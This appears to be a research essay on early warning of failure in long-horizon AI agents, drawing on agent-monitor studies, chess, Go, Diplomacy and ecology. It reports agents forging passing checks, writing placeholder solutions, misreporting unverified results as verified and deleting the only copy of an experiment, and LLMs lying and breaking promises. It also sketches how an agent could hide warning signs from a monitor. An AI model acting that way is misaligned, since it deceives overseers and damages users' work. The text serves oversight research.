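Halfway through the web research, the trajectory showed signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence didn't reflect. At the end, the agent's confidence was a better indicator of failure than the trajectory, perhaps because the agent had by then settled on an answer it could assess.

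### Finding the first mistake

An overseer can also look for an error that has already happened, which doesn't require predicting how the run will end. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent trajectories from software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. They counted a step as a mistake if the agent committed to a decision instead of just reading something, the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led the task away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run, and a third settled their disagreements.

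The agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake, so a first mistake does not by itself decide the outcome. The recovery rate was 72 percent in software engineering, where failing tests expose errors and passing tests confirm repairs, and 19 percent in computer use, where agents get less feedback of this kind. In both domains, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't.

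Mistakes also tended to follow other mistakes. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3 percent of the time after a correct step and 40 percent of the time after a wrong one. But about 84 percent of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so an overseer who checked only the last step would usually have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers used these runs to build Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 trajectories on which a model has to identify the step of the first mistake or declare the run clean. They tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models could read the whole finished run, which gave them a large advantage over a live monitor, but most still failed to find the mistake in most of the longer runs. The strongest model found the exact step in 26.8 percent of the flawed software runs and 32.3 percent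 of the flawed computer-use runs. Allowing an error of three steps either way raised the best scores to about 49 and 54 percent.

Deciding whether a run contains any mistake looks much easier, but less so when the judge is compared with one that flags every run. The researchers scored this task with F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that were flawed with the share of flawed runs that the judge flagged. When most runs are flawed, a judge that flags all of them gets a high F1.

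| Runs | Best exact location | Best F1 for detecting a mistake | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 26.8% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Computer use | 32.3% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| Biological data analysis | 63.2% | 80.0% | 54.3% |

On the two sets of long runs, the best judges barely beat an overseer who flags every run. GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the flawed software runs, but judging from the published figures, it also flagged about 55 percent of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17 percent of the clean runs but missed two thirds of the flawed ones.

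About 43 percent of failed runs had no identifiable first mistake. They failed gradually through several weak decisions, much as players lose an odds game through small errors. These runs contain no decisive step for a monitor trained to find one.

Agents can also cause harm in runs that succeed. A safety audit of the same trajectories found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one of these, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment. Training a monitor only on final results does not teach it to flag such an action.

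### A 4-billion-parameter verifier

The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, to mark each step of a trajectory as correct or incorrect. Scout has 4 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and learned from 1,904 labelled runs. The training had to discourage it from marking every step correct, because the great majority of steps are. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on mistakes would give a model that did this a score of 50%. The researchers multiplied the two accuracies instead, so on a flawed run, a model that gives every step the same label scores zero for its step labels.

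Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates mistakes better than frontier judges many times its size, and that it still works on scientific tasks, which it was not trained on. They also used Scout to choose among five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. Its choices succeeded 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices, a difference of about five tasks. On 500 software tasks, Scout's lead over the best frontier model was only 0.6 percentage points.

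A smaller monitor is therefore not always worse. Training on labelled failures of the right kind seems to matter more here than general ability, which is encouraging for overseers weaker than the agents they watch. But Scout has only judged finished runs, so its results don't show how early it would raise an alarm during a run.

### Alarms during the run

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to detect an AI agent's failure during a run. After every step, the monitor must either let the run continue or raise an alarm and name the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have turned failure into success. Part of the training used pairs of partial runs that were identical except that the longer one had one more step, which was the decisive error. The monitor was trained to let the shorter run continue and to raise the alarm on the longer one.

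The resulting 7-billion-parameter model identified the exact step in 59.5 percent of failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.4 percent of good ones. Its main advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, was that it raised fewer false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the step in 54 percent of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2 percent of good ones.

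The monitor's false-alarm rate would probably be higher in ordinary use. The researchers used successful runs as good examples only if they passed strict checks for invalid tool calls and steps that strayed from the goal, but real successful runs often contain mistakes that the agent later repairs. The researchers also created some of the failed runs by planting an error in a good one, and AI judges voted on where the error lay in the others. The monitor kept its lead on a separate collection of runs called Who&When, where it named the exact step 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1. That collection contains only failures, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

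How often a monitor stops successful runs depends heavily on how its training runs are labelled. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 2,183 runs by agents that operate websites. Their monitors relied only on what an outsider can observe, including the agents' answers when asked repeatedly what they would do next. They trained each monitor twice, once with every step of a failed run labelled as failing and once with only the steps from the first uncorrected critical error onward. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the first method would have stopped 87 to 93 percent of the successful runs and the second about 28 percent. Part of the gap arises because the first method labels more steps as failing, which raises all the risk scores.

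The figures are more useful when the threshold is set to limit false alarms. When the monitor could stop at most 20 percent of successful runs, it caught about 44 percent of failures after the error but before the run ended. With a limit of 5 percent, it caught fewer than a quarter.

Labelling individual steps is expensive, so other groups train monitors only on final results. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a small neural network that reads a run as a sequence of standardised events. It ranked above every baseline, including a language model with no special training, across 24 combinations of benchmark and warning horizon. It caught fewer failures when it had to warn earlier, and the researchers haven't measured how well it works on unfamiliar tasks or agents.

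Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, let the user decide how much accuracy to give up for an earlier warning. Their monitor chooses when to raise an alarm so as to maximise:

value = α × reward for a correct prediction − (1 − α) × cost of delay

The monitor waits for more evidence when α is close to 1 and decides sooner when α is lower. On customer-service conversations, dialogues and two kinds of agent task, it balanced accuracy and earliness better than frontier models prompted for a probability of failure at every step. Each decision cost less than a thousandth as much as one by GPT-5.2.

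The earliest signals come from inside the agent. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In a text-based crafting game, probes predicted failure after the first round with an AUROC of 0.86 for one small model and 0.81 for another. In a simulated online shop, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. Because so little has happened after one round, these early scores may largely reflect how hard the task is for that model. They are good enough for deciding whether to abandon an attempt that takes little compute, but they aren't evidence that the probe has detected anything going wrong.

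### Evidence that nobody used

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents for evidence that could have prompted an earlier warning. In 68 of them, something in the trajectory contradicted a mistaken belief before the run failed. In 60 of those, no agent acted on the contradiction, either because none mentioned it or because an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was using were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had been asked to find as verified.

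The faults typically entered early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through a run. Baidya and colleagues had three AI judges rate every turn of failed runs for its relevance to the failure. Only 5 to 11 percent of turns rated highly, and the first of these came on average between 59 and 84 percent of the way through. The tasks differ, but the findings are compatible, because a wrong assumption can enter a plan early and cause no conspicuous trouble until much later. A monitor that waits for conspicuous trouble will detect the fault late. Checking the agent's beliefs against what it has already read could be much faster, since in 32 of the 95 runs the contradicting evidence was present when the fault first appeared.

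This judgement was made in hindsight. A language model annotated the 95 runs, all of which had failed, and nobody checked whether human annotators agreed with it. Successful runs may also contain many contradictions that turn out not to matter. If so, a monitor that flagged every contradiction would stop many good runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have reached 74 percent of the failures, but they didn't rerun any of them with such a judge.

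Detection alone also did little to correct errors. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

The study also found a flaw in the Who&When runs. In 26 of the 58 runs from one agent system, a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The official labels usually name a different agent as the cause. Failures that no agent caused have therefore raised or lowered some monitors' scores.

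### Why the results differ

| Study | What the monitor must decide | What it can read | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Will this run fail? | The agent's confidence and word probabilities so far | Final answer |
| Baidya and colleagues | Will this run fail, and is it time to say so? | The text so far | Final result |
| Rahman and colleagues | Where was the first mistake? | The whole finished run | People |
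| *AgentForesight* | Has the decisive error happened yet? | The run so far | Planted errors and votes by AI judges |
| Pan and colleagues | Has an uncorrected error happened yet? | Actions, text and web pages so far | An AI judge, checked against people |

Chance limits how well any monitor can predict a future failure. Suppose every agent is doing equally well at the halfway point, and half of them later make a fatal error at random. Even a perfect forecaster would have an AUROC of 0.5 at halfway, no better than guessing. Chance may explain some of the weakness that Li and colleagues measured, but not all of it, because the outside monitor scored 0.680 on runs where the agent's confidence scored 0.560. Restarting many runs from their midpoints would show how much of the outcome was still undecided.

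Detecting an error already made has no such ceiling, since the evidence may all be in the trajectory. But the error doesn't determine the outcome. If a monitor interrupted every software engineering run at the moment of its first mistake, about seven in ten of the interrupted runs would have succeeded without the interruption. Whether the interruptions are worthwhile depends on how much they disrupt the work and whether the mistake could do damage before the agent repairs it.

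The task affects both problems. Early difficulties do little to predict failure in web research, where agents can change direction freely. They matter more in coding, where agents have to keep working with the files they have changed. Short runs also seem easier to judge, based on the scores on biological data analysis.

### Agents that fail by accident

The agents in these experiments fail by mistake and aren't trying to deceive the monitor. An agent that clicks the same button over and over isn't trying to look productive, and one that says it is 55 percent confident has no reason to say 95. Zhang and colleagues planted errors to make runs fail, but they didn't design those errors to evade a monitor.

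The closest examples to an opponent are agents in Rahman and colleagues' trajectories that faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. These agents exploited whatever decided their score, mostly in open-ended tasks without an automatic test. An agent that had also learned to exploit its monitor could stop repeating itself, state suitable levels of confidence and make each step look reasonable.

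KataGo was wrongly confident against an opponent trained to exploit its blind spots. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 on accidental failures could be just as wrong about an agent that had learned what the monitor misses.

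## Which warning signs need no deep understanding of the position?

Training a monitor requires many examples of past failures, which an overseer may not have for a new kind of task. The overseer can still look for warning signs that don't require knowing which moves are good. For example, a beginner watching two grandmasters play chess can count each side's legal moves or notice that one player is taking much longer to move. Players on the worse side of a seemingly level opening tend to take longer.

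### Playing the position out with weak players

The most direct method is to have two weak players finish the game many times and count who wins. Each trial game is called a playout, and a program needs to know only the rules to run one (*On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves*, 2017). Early Go programmers used playouts because nobody could write a formula that scored Go positions well. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how Brügmann's program played random moves to the end of the game and recorded a win or a loss. The program played better than random, though not well. Bouzy and Helmstetter used playouts again in 2003 and got fairly reasonable moves, and adding tree search in 2006 produced a breakthrough. Semi-random moves often work better than purely random ones (*Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, 2023).

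Suppose an overseer runs 100 playouts from move 40 and wins 52 of them, then runs 100 from move 50 and wins 31. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 300 tries, so the position has probably got worse for weak players, even if the overseer can't say why. Smaller changes take more playouts to detect, about 5,000 from each position for a drop from 52 to 50 percent. Because the two weak players are equally strong, the playouts measure only the position, not the Elo gap.

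Random playouts can miss a single narrow refutation. Suppose the opponent can force a win, but only by finding the one right move out of 30 three times in a row. A random player does this once in 27,000 games. Ten thousand playouts would probably not include the win, so the position could score 60 percent and still be lost against an opponent who sees the line. Search traps mislead playouts for this reason. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025) gives an example in which a program found a certain win in two turns, although its score one turn earlier had been only 0.31, on a scale where a certain win is 1.

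Playouts should therefore be more reliable when many continuations lead to the same result. Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, describes chess middlegames roughly as a search for moves after which most continuations win. In endgames, a single path can decide the result.

### Running out of acceptable moves

A losing player often has fewer and fewer moves to choose from. Barthelemy counted legal moves in 2,977 games from the 2021 World Rapid and Blitz Championships and found that winners generally ended up with more than losers. In one game from the 2022 Chess Olympiad, Black gave up a rook for a knight on move 25 and opened a long diagonal. Black then gained a lead in legal moves, and Stockfish's evaluation turned decisively against White. An overseer counting pieces would have thought White was doing well.

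The overseer should compare the two sides' move counts with each other rather than with their own earlier counts, because the count falls in every long game. In games played by Stockfish, it typically rises from 20 to 40 over about 20 moves, then drops back to 20 as pieces come off the board. Much of the winner's advantage in move count may come from having more pieces, in which case counting moves adds little to counting pieces.

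The number of acceptable moves matters more than the number of legal moves, but it is harder to count. Barthelemy used Stockfish to measure the gap between the best and second-best moves, which is typically about 10 centipawns. In a 2023 world championship game, Ding Liren faced a gap of 77 centipawns on move 13, played neither of the two best moves, and lost about eight percentage points of win probability on the Lichess curve. Large gaps are surprisingly common. The number of gaps of size Δ falls roughly as Δ^(−1.8), so if the formula holds over that range, gaps above 100 centipawns are about a sixth as common as gaps above 10.

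But the gaps for the two players rise and fall together, so a large gap shows that someone could soon make a serious mistake but not who. A measure that needs no engine has a similar problem. Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, scores the tension between the pieces and finds that it builds up for about eight moves before its peak, which often marks the turning point of the game. That would be a useful lead time, but the peak usually comes around move 15, so an overseer who became alert at move 7 of every game might do nearly as well.

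An overseer without an engine could use playouts to estimate each move's chance of winning, then count the moves above a threshold. In another example from *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, even the worst available move had an estimated 57 percent chance of winning, so the player was favored whichever move they chose.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is the number of actions that the overseer could still undo. An agent that deletes a backup, sends an email or spends the budget leaves fewer ways to recover. An overseer can often recognise such steps without understanding the plan behind them. But this number will also fall in successful runs, because finishing a task usually requires some steps that can't be undone.

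### Odd moves that keep working

If an opponent's moves keep looking like mistakes but the player keeps ending up worse off, that is evidence that the opponent understands something the player doesn't. To use this sign, an overseer has to write down which moves look bad when they are played and check later how they turned out. Otherwise, the overseer may remember only the ones that worked.

The evidence can build up quickly. Suppose odd-looking moves turn out well 70 percent of the time for an opponent who plans better than the overseer, and 30 percent of the time for one who doesn't. Each success multiplies the odds that the opponent is the better planner by 7/3, and each failure divides them by the same factor. An overseer who starts with a 10 percent belief that the opponent is the better planner reaches 59 percent after three successes in a row and 88 percent after five.

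In game 4 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo had assigned an extremely low probability to Lee's move 78, so an alarm based only on how unlikely a move was would have gone off nine moves before AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning fell. It is unclear how many of Lee's harmless moves would also have set off the alarm.

Strange moves alone are weak evidence of who is winning. When Barthelemy compared where players put their pieces in the Sicilian Defence, Stockfish placed its pieces very differently from the world-class humans. A person playing an engine will therefore see strange moves from the start, while the game is still level.

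The overseer also has to judge correctly whether a move turned out well. In game 5, AlphaGo's sacrificed stones looked like a blunder to Lee for about 20 moves, so he would have recorded them as a failure. Even a correct record of how the opponent's moves turned out mainly measures the opponent's strength. It gives the overseer a reason to get help but doesn't show when the position turned against them.

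### When weak evaluators disagree

An overseer can get a win probability from each of several weak judges and check how much the estimates differ. Suppose three programs give 0.52, 0.50 and 0.18. Their average of 0.40 would not trigger an alarm at the threshold of 0.25, but the low estimate is a reason to look more closely, because the program that gave it may have detected something the others missed.

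This works only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of k judges has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, then:

typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging ten judges' estimates reduces the error to about a third of one judge's if their errors are unrelated, but only to 91 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A high correlation also makes the judges disagree less, so a blind spot they all share produces a wrong answer and no warning.

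Comparing estimates from judges with different training can give an earlier warning than relying on one judge. When KataGo was losing to the program trained to attack it, the two programs strongly disagreed about who was winning, so a third party reading both estimates would have had a reason to investigate long before KataGo's own estimate fell. But disagreement marks positions that are hard to judge, and many of those are not lost, so an overseer who treats every disagreement as a loss will raise many false alarms.

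### Messages before a betrayal

An overseer may be able to learn something from how the other side talks. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. The game has no dice, and players usually need allies to make progress, so a well-timed betrayal can decide the outcome.

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. Players can order their units to support another player's units, so the orders show who is helping whom. The researchers counted two players as friends if they had supported each other repeatedly over at least three seasons, the game's unit of time. They counted a friendship as betrayed if it ended with at least two hostile acts. They matched each betrayed friendship with one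 of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never ended in betrayal. They then examined only messages sent before the last friendly act.

Future betrayers wrote more positively than people in lasting friendships and used fewer words about future plans than their victims. Using features like these, a simple classifier distinguished 663 seasons of friendships that ended in betrayal from 712 seasons of lasting ones with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for always guessing "lasting."

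The researchers note that the classifier outperformed the victims, who were at chance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a player who saw the betrayal coming would have stopped helping, and the friendship would then probably not have qualified for the dataset.

Niculae and colleagues also tested whether messages show when a betrayal is close, which matters more for an overseer. Among friendships that ended in betrayal, the classifier had to pick out the season just before the last friendly act, which described 14 percent of the seasons. Its F1 score was 0.31, while flagging every season would have scored about 0.25. Of its false alarms, 39 percent came within two seasons of the last friendly act. Betrayers were more polite than their victims over the friendship as a whole, but became less polite shortly before they attacked.

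### Who gains if the offer is a lie?

Later work on Diplomacy got better results by examining what a message proposes. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate how each proposal would affect both players. Three quantities were calculated, called the bait, the switch and the edge, which can be illustrated with invented values. Suppose a deal is worth 8 to the recipient if both sides keep it. If the recipient ignores the deal while the proposer keeps it, the recipient gets 6, so the bait is 8 − 6 = 2. If the recipient keeps it and the proposer breaks it, the recipient gets 3, so the switch is 8 − 3 = 5. If the proposer plans to break it anyway and would get 9 if the recipient is fooled but 5 otherwise, the edge is 9 − 5 = 4. A classifier combined these numbers with the text of the message.

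The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games in which players had labelled their own lies. Eighty of the messages were lies.

| Detector | Messages flagged | Lies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using Cicero's estimates | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | about 456 | about 44 |

The language model caught more than half of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, so it was useless as an alarm. The classifier was almost always right when it flagged a message, but it missed three quarters of the lies. Most of the lies it missed contained no specific proposal for it to evaluate. On a larger set of games, reviewers checked its warnings against the orders players later gave and found that 73 percent were correct.

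Cicero's estimates require a good understanding of the game, so a weak overseer can't really use this sign alone. But the overseer can ask the simpler question behind it, just as someone buying a used car can: if this offer is a lie, what does the other side gain if I believe it?

An overseer can also compare promises with actions, which requires no understanding of strategy. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language models playing a sustainability game stated what they would do next turn. Even when the rules did not permit lying, 44 percent of these statements were false. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), models broke 60 to 78 percent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. When broken promises are this common, one of them is weak evidence that a serious betrayal is coming. The overseer can also make the comparison only after a promise has been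 broken, and a single broken promise may be enough to lose the game.

Reading a model's reasoning may not give an earlier warning. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that models broke public promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios, mostly without mentioning it in their reasoning. Cues learned from human betrayers may not apply to models either, since *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that people and language models can negotiate quite differently. A weak model may also be bad at detecting lies, because *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that even models built for reasoning are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

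### Slower recovery before a collapse

Ecologists have looked for warning signs that work without a detailed model of the lake or fishery they are watching. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain why these might exist. As many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains after one time step, and each step adds a new random shock with variance σ². Then:

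variance of the fluctuations = σ² / (1 − a²)

| Fraction remaining after one step (a) | Steps until a disturbance halves | Variance if σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

As *a* approaches 1, the system takes longer to recover, its fluctuations grow, and each measurement becomes more like the one before it (ecologists call this rising autocorrelation).

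In the best case, such warning signs work well. In the experiment described in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues also report in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024) that most early warnings performed well in the majority of the case studies they reviewed.

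Tests on ordinary monitoring data are much less encouraging. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) summarises a study by Burthe and colleagues of 126 long-term records of aquatic life. Variance gave a correct warning in 9 percent of cases, missed the change in 38 percent and raised a false alarm in 53 percent. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023), O'Brien, Deb and colleagues studied plankton in nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance. Combining several species helped only slightly. One version of a machine-learning model detected about 90 percent of the real transitions but also gave warnings for at least 80 percent of the records without a transition.

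Part of the conflict may come from how researchers choose their cases. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that a system can collapse through a run of bad luck, which itself looks like rising variance. Anyone who studies only collapsed systems will therefore find warning signs that had no predictive value.

Many abrupt changes also give no such sign. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a shift caused by a sudden outside shock. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) lists systems that collapse without slowing down, some in which variance falls beforehand, and others that slow down without collapsing. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows that some systems recover faster before a shift. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of system is involved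 can't tell whether rising variance is a good or bad sign.

The most recent test, on honey bees, suggests that a falling average temperature may be a better warning sign than variance or autocorrelation, which are harder to compute. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five hives that collapsed with five that survived. Variance and autocorrelation separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A falling average scored 0.57 with daily data and 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes. Ten hives are too few to show that the average is better. But in the researchers' simulated colonies, variance and autocorrelation took about 1,600 days to give a statistically significant warning, far too long to help a beekeeper.

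A blunder in a level chess position comes suddenly, so an overseer shouldn't expect these signs before it. They might work better in long coding tasks. If an agent needs two steps to repair a failed test early on, then six, then fifteen, its project may be getting harder to rescue, and an overseer can count the steps without reading the code. But most runs probably contain too few failures to establish a trend. Even a clear trend would need a deadline and a decision about how many false alarms to accept for each real failure caught. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) argue this for tipping points in general in *From trends to optimized forecasts*.

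### What does it cost an opponent to hide the signs?

A capable opponent who knows which warning signs the overseer is watching for can try not to show them. Niculae and colleagues say of their own results that betrayals would be unlikely to exist if there were a reliable recipe for spotting them. Scheffer and colleagues describe the same problem in finance, where traders who discover a pattern profit from it until it disappears. Keeping the signs secret helps only until the opponent works out what they are.

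Wording is the easiest sign to change. A betrayer can write less cheerfully and mention next year's plans without weakening their position on the board, and an agent can adjust its stated confidence just as easily. Avoiding surprising moves means sometimes playing weaker ones, but the loss is often small. In a quiet chess position, playing the second-best move instead of a strange best one loses about 10 centipawns, or less than one percentage point of win probability. Twenty such moves lose about two pawns, and Stockfish could still easily beat an amateur after that.

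Playouts are easy to fool when a position has a narrow winning line, and the opponent may be able to steer towards such a position. A varied panel is harder to fool because every judge on it has to be wrong about the same position.

The warning signs hardest to hide are those tied to what the opponent wants. An opponent that never breaks a promise gives up whatever it could have gained by breaking one. A lie is hardly worth telling unless it benefits the liar, and anyone able to estimate that benefit can notice it. It is also hard for an opponent to avoid taking away the other side's options. A chess player can't give checkmate while the king has an escape, but can leave plenty of harmless moves available until the end. Unlike a chess player, an overseer of an AI agent can require approval before any step that can't be undone. An agent that needs such a step then has to reveal it while the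 overseer can still refuse.

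## How could early warnings for long plans be tested?

An overseer can watch for all of these signs and still notice too late. To measure this, an experimenter needs to know when the position turned bad, when the overseer recognised it, and whether help at that moment would have saved the game. Chess experiments can provide all three with few resources.

### The games and the evaluators

The evaluators in this experiment oversee the weaker side in games against a stronger one. Using evaluators of different strengths on the same games varies the Elo gap while keeping the games fixed. Bringing in stronger opponents would also change the games, so a longer detection lag might come from the different games rather than the gap.

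Suppose the stronger side is a program that plays at about 2300, and the weaker side is a program that imitates human players rated 1900. Evaluators rated 2300, 2100, 1900 and 1500 watch the same games, so they are 0, 200, 400 and 800 points below the stronger side. Both players have to be programs so that the experimenters can replay positions later. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* points out that Stockfish's Elo settings only put its levels in order and are not human ratings, so the programs' ratings need checking in games against people.

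Each evaluator judges 60 games. The weaker side loses 20, wins 20, and draws 20 that stay level throughout. Such wins are rare at this gap in strength, so the experimenters would have to generate thousands of games and select from them. Games in the three groups also need to be similar in length, so that evaluators can't tell the groups apart by length alone. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested failure monitors on simulated robot arms. Every failed run ended at the same time limit, so a score that only counted how long a run had lasted separated the failures from the successes perfectly.

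Another group should play the weaker side. Lee Sedol may have sensed trouble against AlphaGo that the commentators missed, and only a group that plays can show whether players often notice trouble that observers miss. This group's results will be noisier because its members won't all face the same positions.

Language models could also serve as evaluators, but they have read a lot about chess and may remember some positions. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *GENSTRAT* with a program that invents new two-player betting games. They solved 27 of the games exactly, which gives a perfect reference evaluator. In those games, the best language models did about as well as perfect play, while weaker models lost. But the program rejects any game that averages more than ten moves per player under random play, so positions have little time to get worse gradually.

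### Estimates and a single alarm

Every five moves, the evaluators give two probabilities that the weaker side will win, one for the actual players and one assuming the players are equally strong. They do not see the engine's estimate. The experimenters use the second probability to measure recognition. They can also compare each evaluator's Brier score with that of someone who knows only the players' ratings.

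The evaluators may also raise one alarm per game, at any time. Deciding when to raise it is a separate skill from noticing a problem. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) improved on the fixed-threshold rule for giving a weak chess player a single tip. Under the new rule, the adviser steps in only when it would gain at least as much as the most it expects to gain by waiting. This raised the player's average score from 0.656 to 0.705. An evaluator might similarly notice a problem at move 30 but not raise the alarm until move 40. Its stated probabilities would show that it had noticed in time but acted late.

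The experimenters have to decide beforehand how to count each alarm:

| When the alarm comes | How it counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| In a game with no turning point, or more than 10 moves before it | False alarm | −3 |
| Up to 10 moves before the turning point | Early warning | +1 |
| From the turning point to the point of no return | In time | +1 |
| After the point of no return | Too late | 0 |

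Under this scoring, an alarm is worth raising only if the evaluator is at least 75 percent sure it isn't false. An evaluator who raises the alarm on the first move of every game ends up with −180 points.

The ten-move window is arbitrary, but some window is necessary. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when extra training is making a language model misbehave. In 24 runs, both the predicted and the measured misbehaviour crossed the danger threshold. The alarm came before the measured crossing in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The monitor also raised five false alarms, all in runs that later crossed the threshold, so they would have counted as early warnings with a wide enough window. However, *PrefixGuard* reports that monitors trained with an unlimited window gave the longest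 lead but were predicting that a run would fail eventually, not that it was about to.

### The same false-alarm rate for everyone

A nervous evaluator will have a shorter detection lag than a calm one, even if they understand the positions equally well. To compare them fairly, the experimenters can choose the same false-alarm rate for every evaluator in advance, such as 10 percent. Each evaluator first judges some practice games, and the experimenters find the probability threshold at which that evaluator's estimates would have set off an alarm in 10 percent of the games without a turning point. They then apply that threshold to the evaluator's estimates in the real test.

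De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* to test monitors that read a language model's activations as it writes. They tried to predict when three small models would get stuck repeating themselves. The usual score, AUROC, was almost useless for choosing a monitor that warns early. In one model, it stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the monitor read, but monitors reading the best layer flagged seven times as much of the text just before the repetition as those reading the worst. With false alarms allowed in 5 percent of the responses that didn't get stuck, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 words or word fragments before the repetition in two models, and after it had started in the third.

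The researchers also compared each monitor with random alarms set to the same false-alarm rate. Some random alarms come early by luck, particularly when the failure starts late. The chess experiment needs the same comparison, and another with a rule that raises the alarm at a fixed move in every game. Beating random alarms isn't enough, because a monitor that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately reversed still did better than random alarms in all four of their test sets.

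### Handing over the position

At each alarm, a stronger player takes over the weaker side, and the experimenters play out the rest of the game many times. They do the same from the turning point and from several later moves. Suppose they apply this to the invented 60-move game and put the point of no return at the last move from which the helper saves at least 15 percent of the games:

| Helper takes over at | Games saved out of 32 | Rescue rate |
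|---|---|---|
| Move 24 (turning point) | 20 | 63% |
| Move 30 | 15 | 47% |
| Move 37 (alarm) | 9 | 28% |
| Move 42 (point of no return) | 5 | 16% |
| Move 46 | 1 | 3% |

The alarm came five moves before the point of no return, so it counts as timely. But the chance of a rescue had already fallen by more than half during the 13-move lag. Experimenters should report the rescue rate at the alarm as well as the lead time.

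The closest precedent is a study of coding agents. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 47 failed attempts to fix real software bugs. They rebuilt the computer's state at various steps, restarted the agent from each, and counted how often it succeeded. Measuring one attempt took an average of 331 restarts. In 30 of the 47 attempts, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps instead of mostly at one. The largest drop typically came 28 percent of the way through, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later, so an overseer would have had to react quickly.

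With 32 restarts, Shen and colleagues' estimates had a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which makes it hard to locate a point of no return exactly. Chess programs can replay a position many more times. Using 400 replays per position would reduce the error to at most 2.5 points, and Keren played a million games for each score reported.

Shen and colleagues restarted the same agent, so they measured what it could still achieve alone. An agent's chances can change a lot with different help. In one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, 14 of 66 failed runs had a point from which the robot could still succeed at least half the time by simply carrying on. When it first made a scripted recovery movement, the count rose to 33. In a test with a less reliable robot, the same movement lowered the count from 51 to 41 out of 87. The chess experiment should therefore compare at least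 two kinds of help, such as a full takeover and a single suggested move.

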